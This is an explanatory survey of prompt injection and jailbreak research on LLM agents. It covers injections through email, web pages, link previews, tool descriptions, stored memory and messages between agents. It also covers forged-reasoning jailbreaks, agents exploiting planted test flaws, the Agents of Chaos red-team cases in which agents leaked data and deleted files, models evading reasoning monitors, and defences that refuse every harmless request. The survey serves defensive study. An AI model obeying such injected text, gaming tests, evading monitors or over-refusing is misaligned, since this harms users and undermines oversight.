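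Two experts judged all 816 answers from the project to be specific and usable. But the researchers had already judged them all harmful, so the experts' agreement doesn't show how they would have treated a borderline answer. Even if a tenth of the answers were misjudged, the project would still have produced more than 700 harmful answers, compared with 8 in chat.

### Which descriptions of a task lead agents to look for flaws

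A developer might reframe a task without meaning any harm, such as by calling it a game to make the agent more thorough. *Invitations to Search* (Mouzouni, 2026) tested which sentences in a system prompt lead coding agents to look for a planted flaw. The first version, from April 2026, reported 10,000 trials and a taxonomy of what makes agents exploit vulnerabilities. A corrected version in November made a narrower claim, based mainly on 4,968 valid trials.

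The agents had to write short programs and run a set of tests on them. Mouzouni had planted a hidden file that made the testing software report success whatever the agent wrote. Every system prompt included an instruction to respect all rules and access policies. Every prompt except the baseline also used one of 36 sentences, in 12 groups, to replace or extend the agent's plain job description. Software flagged a trial if a tool call contained one of 11 keywords, most of which matched the names of the planted files.

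The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, the model that reacted most strongly. Each range covers several sentences or repeated runs.

| What the system prompt added | Flagged trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The task is a puzzle and may have hidden clues | 39% |
| The task is a contest to find a hidden "flag" | 34% |
| The project may contain hidden surprises | 22% |
| Always check for hidden files | 20% |
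| The task is a coding competition, so use every advantage | 5% |
| The agent has special authority over the system | 0–4% |
| The agent is an exceptional engineer | 0–2% |
| Nothing the agent does will have lasting consequences | 0–2% |
| The agent will receive a bonus, lose its job or appear on a leaderboard | 0% |

The invitation to search mattered more than the game. The competition had little effect, while the instruction to check for hidden files had a clear effect without mentioning a game. Appeals to good causes and prompts to reason carefully had no detectable effect on Claude. But with about 50 trials for each sentence, the experiment could easily miss a true rate of up to about 15%. Technical errors also removed a third of the attempted trials, including all of Claude's trials with sentences about time pressure in the main test.

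Other models reacted less. In the contest to find a flag, the software flagged 13% of trials for o4-mini, 10% for GPT-5-mini and 9% for DeepSeek-V3. It flagged none of GPT-4.1's 2,250 trials. Two OpenAI models from March 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, also had rates at or near zero, but Mouzouni couldn't tell whether the cause was better safety training, lower ability or a limit on output length.

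Mouzouni also told the agent that it was on a "red team", a group that attacks a system to test its defences. This raised the rate to 14% for o4-mini and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the Claude figure comes from one run of 50. It had almost no effect on the other models. The role resembles GTG-1002's cover story, but GTG-1002's operators lied about who they were, whereas Mouzouni's prompt gave the agent a role.

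An agent can look for the planted file without cheating. Mouzouni examined 25 recorded runs from a separate set, and the software had flagged two of them. In both, Claude read the file but still wrote a correct program, and it mentioned the file in its report. No rule forbade reading the file, and a model told to look for hidden things may have been following its instructions. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents interpret a goal than about how to make them break a rule.

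It also cannot show that the instruction to respect rules was useless, because every prompt in the main test contained that instruction. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with ones that stated principles for the agent to follow. With ordinary prompts, coding agents often tried to exploit flaws in software engineering tests, for example by looking for the published solution. With the principles, attempts fell to single-digit percentages and successful exploits to nearly zero in most categories. Three AI judges decided what counted as an exploit, and when the agents had no network access, the judges disagreed about success in up to a quarter of the runs on some tests.

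## Instructions hidden in web pages, files, tools and messages

An attacker who controls the scaffold can write any role or purpose into the model's input. An outsider who controls only the text of an email or a web page can also steer an agent, because the scaffold adds that text to the same input.

### One sentence in Hannah's mail

Suppose a stranger emails Hannah a quote for cleaning the building's windows. Near the bottom, the stranger asks her agent to forward her lawyer's latest message to a certain address. Hannah then asks her agent to go through the morning's mail and book Peter's meeting.

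When the model calls the mail-reading tool, the scaffold appends the quote to the input in a block marked as a tool result, so the sentence enters as data. On its next pass, the model predicts what should follow the whole text. In its training examples, an assistant usually carried out requests like this one. If that pattern affects the prediction more than the block's marking does, the model outputs a call to send mail, with the stranger's address and the lawyer's message as arguments. The scaffold has no record of which sentence led to the call. It sends the message with Hannah's login, and the mail server accepts it because the login is valid. The model then books the meeting as usual.

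The PDF that took over Manus and the web page that took over Auto-GPT both let someone without authority get an agent to misuse the authority it had. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

This injection is also a jailbreak, because it breaks the developer's forwarding rule.

### How a model infers who is speaking

Labeling text as a tool result often doesn't stop a model from following instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so text that sounds like a user gets a user's authority even when it is labeled as tool output. They call this role confusion.

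In their main test, the researchers imitated the model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning in a clipped, recognisable style before they answer, and then act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model write a passage in that style, arguing that a harmful request was allowed, and added it to the request in an ordinary chat message. They tried this on six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5, with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 17% and 52% in the GPT-5 models and above 80% in the others.

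Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63% success). But when a model rewrote the same arguments in plainer prose, average success fell from 61% to 10%. For gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure lowered the success rate from 61% to 26%, although the paper elsewhere reports an original rate above 80% for that model.

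This is strong evidence that style can give text authority. However, the forged reasoning was in the user's own message, so the fall from 61% to 10% doesn't measure attacks hidden in web pages. To test those, Ye and colleagues hid text in 100 Wikipedia pages and asked an agent with a command line to summarise them. An ordinary injected command to upload a file of secrets worked at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%.

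The researchers also studied the activations of four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, on the same web text under five different role labels, so it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then put real users' messages under the tool label. The probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, depending on the model, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

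In a final test, the researchers put the same file-upload command into 212 framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

That result is a correlation, and a framing might raise both the score and the agent's compliance for separate reasons. But the score still predicted success among framings that all claimed to come from the user. A stronger test would be to lower the user signal directly in the activations, as other researchers have done with refusal, and check whether the agent stops obeying.

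Role confusion probably doesn't explain every injection. Ordinary commands in web pages nearly always failed on five of the six models, although the probes suggest that the models still represent user-like text as user text when it is labelled as tool output. Ye and colleagues think these models have memorised common attacks, and that attackers can get around this by using unfamiliar ones. An injection may also succeed without imitating anyone, if its text seems useful for the task or if the scaffold puts it in a trusted part of the input.

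### Web pages and link previews

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested products already on the market. They built a website for a fictional refrigerator and wrote Reddit posts that directed agents there. Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer, followed a post to the site and entered the user's card number and address in 10 out of 10 trials. In similar tests, it downloaded and ran an unknown program and sent a phishing email from the user's account, each in 10 out of 10 trials. A second agent, MultiOn, also fell for the attacks, but its maker took it offline before the researchers could measure how often.

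The attacker needed only a Reddit account and a website. But the researchers started counting only after the agent opened the post, and they chose an obscure product so that a search would find the post. An attacker targeting people who want ordinary shoes would have to compete with every other page about shoes.

When the researchers sent Computer Use straight to the malicious site, the theft failed in all 10 trials. They conclude that the agent trusted Reddit. But these trials also left out the Reddit post, which told the agent to complete the user's request on the malicious site. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have shown whether Reddit's reputation or the post's instruction made the difference.

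They also planted one document in a database of more than 10,000 documents that PaperQA, a research agent, could search. The planted document described its method for making a certain chemical as the most efficient. When they asked PaperQA for the best way to make that chemical, it retrieved the planted document in all 100 trials.

Newer models resist individual attempts much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models used as agents. Participants controlled outside content such as emails, documents or code, and had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts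 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attack can come from a page the user has not opened, because many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation, including its title and a description that people rarely see. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, hid instructions in these previews and in the text of pages, then asked an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B to summarise each page. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer looked harmless. It never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

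The attacker needed to control only the page, but the researchers made the rest of the attack easy by putting a secret key directly in the model's input and giving the agent a minimal system prompt. The 88% is therefore poor evidence of how often real products leak. The experiment is more useful for showing that a check on final answers can miss nearly every theft.

In half the runs, the hidden instructions told the agent to send the key in four pieces, which would make each request look less suspicious. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it was told to send the key whole. It's unclear how often the attacker could have rebuilt the key. The paper reports that fewer runs leaked something in the first three requests than in the first request alone, which is impossible.

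### Tool descriptions

An outsider who supplies a tool also writes its description. Many agents get outside tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. If Hannah connected a weather tool this way, the tool's description could include a rule that all outgoing mail must first go to a "security" address. The agent might then change the recipient the next time it sent mail, without calling the weather tool.

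In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,348 attacks of this kind, based on 45 real MCP servers, and tested them on 20 model settings. The success rate averaged 36.5% and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked best (46.7% on average). The attacker needed to control one tool description on a server the user had connected.

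The models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks failed because the model ignored the rule, so a low success rate may reflect weak instruction-following rather than caution. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3.

Wording that works in a web page may fail in a tool description. Wang and colleagues took injections that an older test had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. These succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for attacks the team wrote specifically for descriptions. They suggest that a bare command in a description fails because it doesn't specify when the agent should act. Their own attacks stated when to act and gave a plausible reason, so the text resembled a tool's ordinary rules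 of use more than a message from a user. Role confusion, at least in the sense of imitating the user, doesn't explain that difference well.

Wang and colleagues scored the calls that models requested. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) instead ran agents in an isolated environment and checked for actual effects, testing each of 32 attacks five times. Attacks that tried to run a command succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 96% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 15% against Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also almost always finished the user's task.

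Newer models resist some of these attacks better. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to an agent, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average success rates of three attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions fell from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39%, and from 35% to 17%. Two attacks that exploited the way pages register tools still worked 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models.

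### Stored memory

An injection can outlast its session if the agent saves it to memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested documents designed to make an assistant save a false fact about its user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain website. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave the assistant. The attacker couldn't see or edit the memory and took no part in the later session.

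The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, the scaffold retrieves it in a later session, and the model acts on it. The researchers tested these stages separately, so that a model that rarely stored false memories would still be tested on the later ones. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last column counts only tests related to the memory, with the memory already in the model's input.

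| Model | Stored the false memory | Acted on it in a related task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

The scaffold retrieved the memory in 94% to 98% of related tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When separate software managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

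Claude was protected mainly because it seldom stored the false memory. In a manual check on the public Claude website, it stored the memory in 24 of 25 cases (96%), but Pulipaka and colleagues had picked those cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so 96% is not an estimate of the usual rate.

Storage also changes how the false fact appears to the model. It first arrives in a stranger's document, but in the later session the scaffold presents it as something the assistant knows about its user. The model can therefore identify every role correctly and still do what the attacker wants. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, false memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Memories from tool results or other agents did more damage than those from the user's input.

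Success rates like these depend on test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, which reportedly got its text into memory over 95% of the time, had been tested mostly in idealised settings. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings, so developers who make memory more selective lose some of that help.

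### Messages between agents

If agents pass instructions to each other, an attacker may need to reach only one of them. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents based on Auto-GPT's design. They sent one malicious message to one agent, but never to the manager or the agent that operated the laboratory's robot. They counted the attack as successful if the agent operating the robot eventually ran code that would cause an explosion.

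Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 42 of 180 simulations (23%) across five OpenAI models, and in half of the simulations that used GPT-4o mini. The agents usually passed on the instruction in their own words, so a filter that matched the original text would have missed many of the later messages.

The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to each agent's system prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. To check whether the defences also made agents refuse harmless requests, the researchers sent them odd but harmless ones and counted how many the agents accepted.

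| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist them actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents much less cooperative. In one version of GPT-4o, the instruction to resist actively cut acceptance of odd requests from 92% to 17%. The false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation on average. It is less certain that they were safer than the instructions, because the best false memory and the best instruction differed by only four simulations out of 180. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, and the researchers used just six requests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks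 were simple.

### Agents of Chaos

For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers were free to try whatever they liked on six OpenClaw agents, without the fixed tasks and attacks used in simulations. The agents had email accounts, Discord chat, memory and command lines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes 11 case studies and five more in which the agents mostly resisted. Most of the attackers could message the agents directly, which is more access than someone has who can only plant instructions in a web page. OpenClaw's security advice warns against giving untrusted people that access.

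One attack used a file that its author could change later. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher then edited the document to add "holidays" with special rules. Ash refused about half the time, but after each refusal the researcher reworded the rules until it complied. Ash tried to make another agent shut down by emailing it, removed people from the server, and shared the document with other agents without being asked.

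In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In a channel where they had already spoken, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused to comply. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and settings files, and gave the researcher administrative access. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but then sent the stranger the full text of the email, including the number.

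Other attacks failed. A researcher tried an encoded command in a fake system broadcast, instructions written in an image, false settings and invented tags claiming special authority. The agent rejected them all, including more than 14 variations on the tags. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails, despite repeated arguments that it had been given access to the files for that purpose. Two agents running on Claude also rejected an email, supposedly from their real owner, saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen.

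Most of the failed attacks resembled well-known tricks, while many of the successful ones resembled ordinary requests from colleagues. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models recognise familiar attacks better than they track who is speaking. The failure of the invented tags fits that view less well, because plain claims of authorship often worked in their experiments, though on different models.

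Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so they didn't measure success rates or record every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one of them thought of opening a private channel. Each Discord user has a permanent ID that is the same in every channel, so the scaffold could have compared the sender's ID with the owner's before passing on any command.

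## What defences achieve

Software can check a Discord user's ID because Discord records who owns each account. Hidden instructions are harder to stop because a scaffold has no similar record of which sentences in an email are attacks. Developers can train the model to resist them, filter its inputs and outputs, check each action before the scaffold runs it, or limit what the agent can access. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them, so testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate how well it works.

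### Training the model

Developers can train a model against injections by giving it tasks in which the data contains a stray instruction, and reinforcing answers that follow the user's instruction and ignore the injected one. The trained model needs no extra software when it runs. But only someone who can change the model's weights can train it, so Hannah's developer would probably have to rely on the company that supplies the model.

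*SecPO* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B to resist injections using ordinary instruction-following examples and no agent runs, and the resistance carried over to agents. No injection succeeded in fixed attacks from two test sets, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With an earlier training method, Meta-SecAlign, 2.2% succeeded on AgentDojo and 4.8% on AgentDyn. In one medical test case, the user's request and the injection both concerned a patient's diagnosis, and the injection asked for a plausible wrong answer. The SecPO model gave the right diagnosis, while the Meta-SecAlign model gave the wrong one.

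A low success rate for fixed attacks can be misleading. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign against an attacker that trained over many rounds, and by the last round 69.5% of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

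*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* trains Qwen3-8B to restate the user's goal before it acts, point out any injection, and consider which tool call the injection might cause. A short instruction in the system prompt triggers these steps. The researchers also gave this instruction to the model without the fine-tuning to test whether the instruction would work by itself.

| Type of task | Untrained model | Untrained, with the instruction | Trained, with the instruction |
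|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31.25% | 36.81% | 4.86% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.10% | 54.29% | 1.90% |
| Travel | 32.14% | 9.29% | 0.00% |
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 1.79% | 3.04% | 0.17% |
| Attack success rate overall | 16.97% | 14.75% | 1.05% |

The instruction helped a great deal on travel tasks but made results slightly worse on banking and workspace tasks, so most of the improvement came from the training. The overall rates also obscure large differences between task types. The untrained model's overall rate is 17% because attacks rarely worked on workspace tasks, which must make up more than half the test. For a company whose agent reads Slack messages, the 58% rate on Slack tasks is more relevant.

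#### A larger collection of attacks

Developers can collect training attacks automatically by running a program that attacks the agent and saves every injection that works. They then retrain the agent on the collection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which the larger of two collections produced the weaker agent. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They retrained the model separately on each program's collection, then tested each retrained version with three attacks that were new to it.

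| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which an attack worked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest attack success rate after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40 tasks) | 27.5% (11 of 40 tasks) |

The researchers suspect that once a program finds a trick that works, it reuses the trick on task after task with new wording. Both programs have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer sometimes passed them by changing capital letters. An agent retrained on thousands of copies of a few tricks may learn to resist only those tricks.

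A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so 47.5% isn't a typical failure rate. The two collections of attacks came from different programs, so they differed in content as well as size. The experiment is good evidence that a count of successful attacks is a poor guide to the quality of a defence, but it doesn't show that adding attacks to a given collection does harm. Training one copy of the model on all of PISmith's attacks and another on a random half would test that.

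The same team built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. Standard injections then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

Zorz notes that standard training methods can teach an agent to abandon the whole job when it meets suspicious text, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE seems to have avoided this, since its version of Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 61.86% for the original model.

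Progress can also reverse between releases. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful agent requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and, across difficult requests in general, refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI then found that its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the problem only partly fixed.

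### Filtering inputs and outputs

Filters, like the classifiers around Fable 5, screen text entering or leaving the main model. The companies that run the largest models combine filters with training. OpenAI says it protects against cyber abuse with trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later searches of records for signs of abuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations instead of its text.

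Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences in one agent, with Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing the final answers. Some defences screened or reworded the request, some read the model's internal state, and others revised the answer. The researchers applied nine jailbreak attacks to each of 50 harmful instructions, for 450 attempts per defence.

| Defence | How it works | Average attack success rate |
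|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.00% |
| SafeProbing | Reads the model's own signals of harm as it writes | 5.11% |
| Aligner | A second model revises unsafe answers | 4.22% |
| JBShield | Alters activations linked to safety | 3.56% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the request before the model reads it | 0.67% |
| Prompt Guard | A classifier screens the input | 0% |

These averages understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the most effective attack. ICD, which shows the model examples of refusals, cut the success rate of three of the nine attacks to zero, but AutoDAN still succeeded 66% of the time and CodeChameleon 46%.

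#### Over-refusal

Despite its perfect score, Prompt Guard refused all 250 harmless requests in the test of over-refusal, which measured the share of such requests that a system refused, wholly or in part. Another defence, Robust Aligned, also refused all of them. The requests came from XSTest, a collection that deliberately includes innocent questions with alarming words, so the rate on Hannah's mail might be lower. But a filter that blocks everything doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and its developer would have to adjust it before anyone could judge it fairly.

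Filters that screen incoming data cause a different problem. Zorz points out that a detection tool may discard an entire email if it looks suspicious. If someone had hidden an injection in a long thread that also contained Peter's request, Hannah would be safe from the attack but wouldn't get her meeting.

#### Delay

On the researchers' hardware, a Qwen agent took an average of 72 seconds to respond without a defence, 141 seconds with SafeProbing, and 825 seconds (nearly 14 minutes) with SmoothLLM, which runs the model on randomly altered copies of the request. Faster machines would shorten these times, but the ratios show how much extra computation these defences need. Some of the strictest defences looked fast only because they ended harmless requests instead of completing them.

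The delay from a defence can multiply in an agent. Hannah's agent queried its model four times to book one meeting, so a defence that ran on every query would add its delay four times.

#### Whether an undefended agent is good enough

When Mia and colleagues combined security, usefulness and speed into one score, the agent with no added defence came third on Qwen and second on Llama. They conclude that the models' own training already gives substantial protection. That conclusion holds for the plainly worded requests used in the ranking. The undefended Qwen agent helped with only 3.67% of those, and the top-ranked defence, a simple safety reminder, lowered the rate to 1.01%. With 200 harmful prompts, that is a fall from about seven harmful answers to two, a small gain to weigh against any loss of usefulness or speed. Under the nine jailbreaks, an undefended agent failed about a third of the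 time, so a defence could prevent many more failures.

#### Safe answers after unsafe steps

In another experiment, the team ran tasks from AgentHarm under three attacks. One targeted the agent's planning, one planted false memories, and one generated jailbreak prompts whose effects could spread from planning to tool calls and the final answer. The team judged the planning, memory and tool steps separately from the answer, and found that a defence could suppress an unsafe answer while the earlier steps remained unsafe. A filter on the final answer cannot undo those steps because it runs after them.

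### Checking each action

A developer can check the model's output earlier, before the scaffold executes it. Mia and colleagues describe several such designs. With Progent, the developer lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use, and software compares every call with the list. For Hannah's request, the list might permit reading mail, reading the calendar and creating one event. The software can narrow the list automatically but needs approval to widen it, so an injection can't add permission to send mail unnoticed.

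AgentSpec lets a developer write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule could stop any outgoing message to an address that Hannah has never used and ask her about it. But the rule applies to one step at a time, and two permitted steps can be harmful together. For example, an agent could copy a lease into a calendar event and later add a guest, who could then read the lease.

AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused a call by replaying the agent's step with that text changed and checking whether the model still proposes the same action. If the call to forward mail disappears when the stranger's quote is removed, the quote probably caused it. This works less well when the user has asked the agent to act on outside text. Hannah's meeting is on Wednesday because of what Peter wrote, so a legitimate booking also depends on his email. The replays require extra computation.

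Memory needs a similar check, because a saved note loses its link to the document it came from. SMSR attaches a cryptographic tag to each note so that the scaffold can verify where the note came from. This would help against forged notes, but the tag can't show that a note is true.

A developer can use a second model as a monitor instead of relying on fixed rules. A monitor can recognise harm that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also make mistakes, and its accuracy may depend on how much the agent reveals. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a test in which a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught all of its sabotage. When the model stopped writing out its reasoning, the monitor missed 9.2%. The test concerned a model's own sabotage rather than injections, but a monitor looking for injections would face the same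 difficulty. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The strictest designs are built on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an injection, so they ensure that obeying does little damage. The simplest way is to withhold a permission from the agent. CaMeL, from 2025, goes further by fixing the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. Mia and colleagues explain that it separates control flow (which steps run, in what order) from data flow, and takes the control flow only from the user's trusted request.

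In Hannah's case, the work would go roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives Hannah's request and the tool schemas, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's messages, finds Peter's, reads the calendar for the days he suggests, and creates an event in a free slot.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To find the days in Peter's message, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This model can only fill in blanks, such as "Tuesday or Wednesday" and "30 minutes".
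3. The software labels each value with its source and with the people who may receive it.
4. Before creating the event, the software checks those labels against the developer's policy. Peter may receive the time and place. He may not receive text from the lawyer's message, so the software would block an event that contained any.

The stranger's quote for window cleaning still contains an instruction to forward the lawyer's message. But the program has no step that sends mail, and nothing in an email can add one. Even if the email completely misleads the second model and it returns nonsense, the worst result would be a meeting at the wrong time.

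*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) collects related designs that aim to stop untrusted text from triggering an action with consequences once the agent has read it. In the most restrictive, the model picks from a list of approved actions and never reads the results, so Hannah's agent could open her calendar for her but couldn't find a free hour in it. A looser pattern fixes the list of tool calls in advance but lets the model read the results. An injection then can't add a call, though it might still change the wording of a planned reply. A third pattern gives each message to a separate model that can return only a limited answer, such as whether the sender wants a meeting. This prevents an attack in one message from affecting how the agent reads the others, but the agent can't easily compare two messages.

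#### Tasks that become impossible

All these designs reduce the flexibility that makes agents useful. The table covers the case where the agent must fix its plan before it reads any mail and Hannah doesn't approve changes along the way.

| Hannah's request | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the meeting that Peter wants | Yes | The steps are known in advance, and only the day and length come from the email |
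| Send my lawyer the dates she asks for | Yes, if the policy lets the lawyer see them | The recipient comes from Hannah |
| Do what the insurer's email tells us to do | No | The email would have to supply the steps |
| Deal with this morning's mail | No | The planner can't know what the messages will require |
| Find out why the heating software fails, and fix it | Mostly not | Each error message determines the next command |

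The developer could let the agent stop after reading the insurer's email and show Hannah a new plan. She would have to spot any step that didn't belong, and she would probably stop reading the plans carefully after reviewing many of them.

Mia and colleagues note that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on a trusted request and correctly written policies. If Hannah pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the planner will treat it as hers. Information can still leak through side channels (for instance, the time of an agent's visit to a website might reveal something), and several permitted flows may combine into a forbidden one.

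A developer might also trust the wrong part of the scaffold. Willison describes an OpenAI report that models in training wrote injections into their own compaction summaries, which replace the earlier conversation. A scaffold that treats only outside documents as untrusted would trust such a summary.

### Current injection rates

Several companies now publish injection results with each model. They usually separate direct injections, which arrive in the conversation, from indirect ones, which are hidden in documents, web pages or tool results. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT company, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a defence rate of 99.99% against direct injections, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the same rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Indirect injections succeed much more often, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show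 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found for the previous generation. Hannah's agent is exposed mainly to indirect injections.

The table adds results from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and by Digital Applied for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
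| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | Indirect injections | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Indirect injections | 8.5% |
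| GPT-6 Sol | October | Indirect injections | 2.87% |

Only results from the same test are comparable. Claude's coding results were worse in June than in February, but a harder test could easily produce the same change. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is more informative because both figures come from one comparison. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed to when it operated a screen.

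Low injection rates don't measure protection against misuse by the agent's own user. Companies rely partly on other safeguards to prevent that. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5.2 target dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology, so they wouldn't necessarily block an agent from forwarding a letter.

### A hundred attempts

Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

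1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The attacker passes even odds on the 69th attempt. A defence that stopped 99.9% would reduce the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but sending an email costs almost nothing, and after 1,000 attempts the chance would be 63% again.

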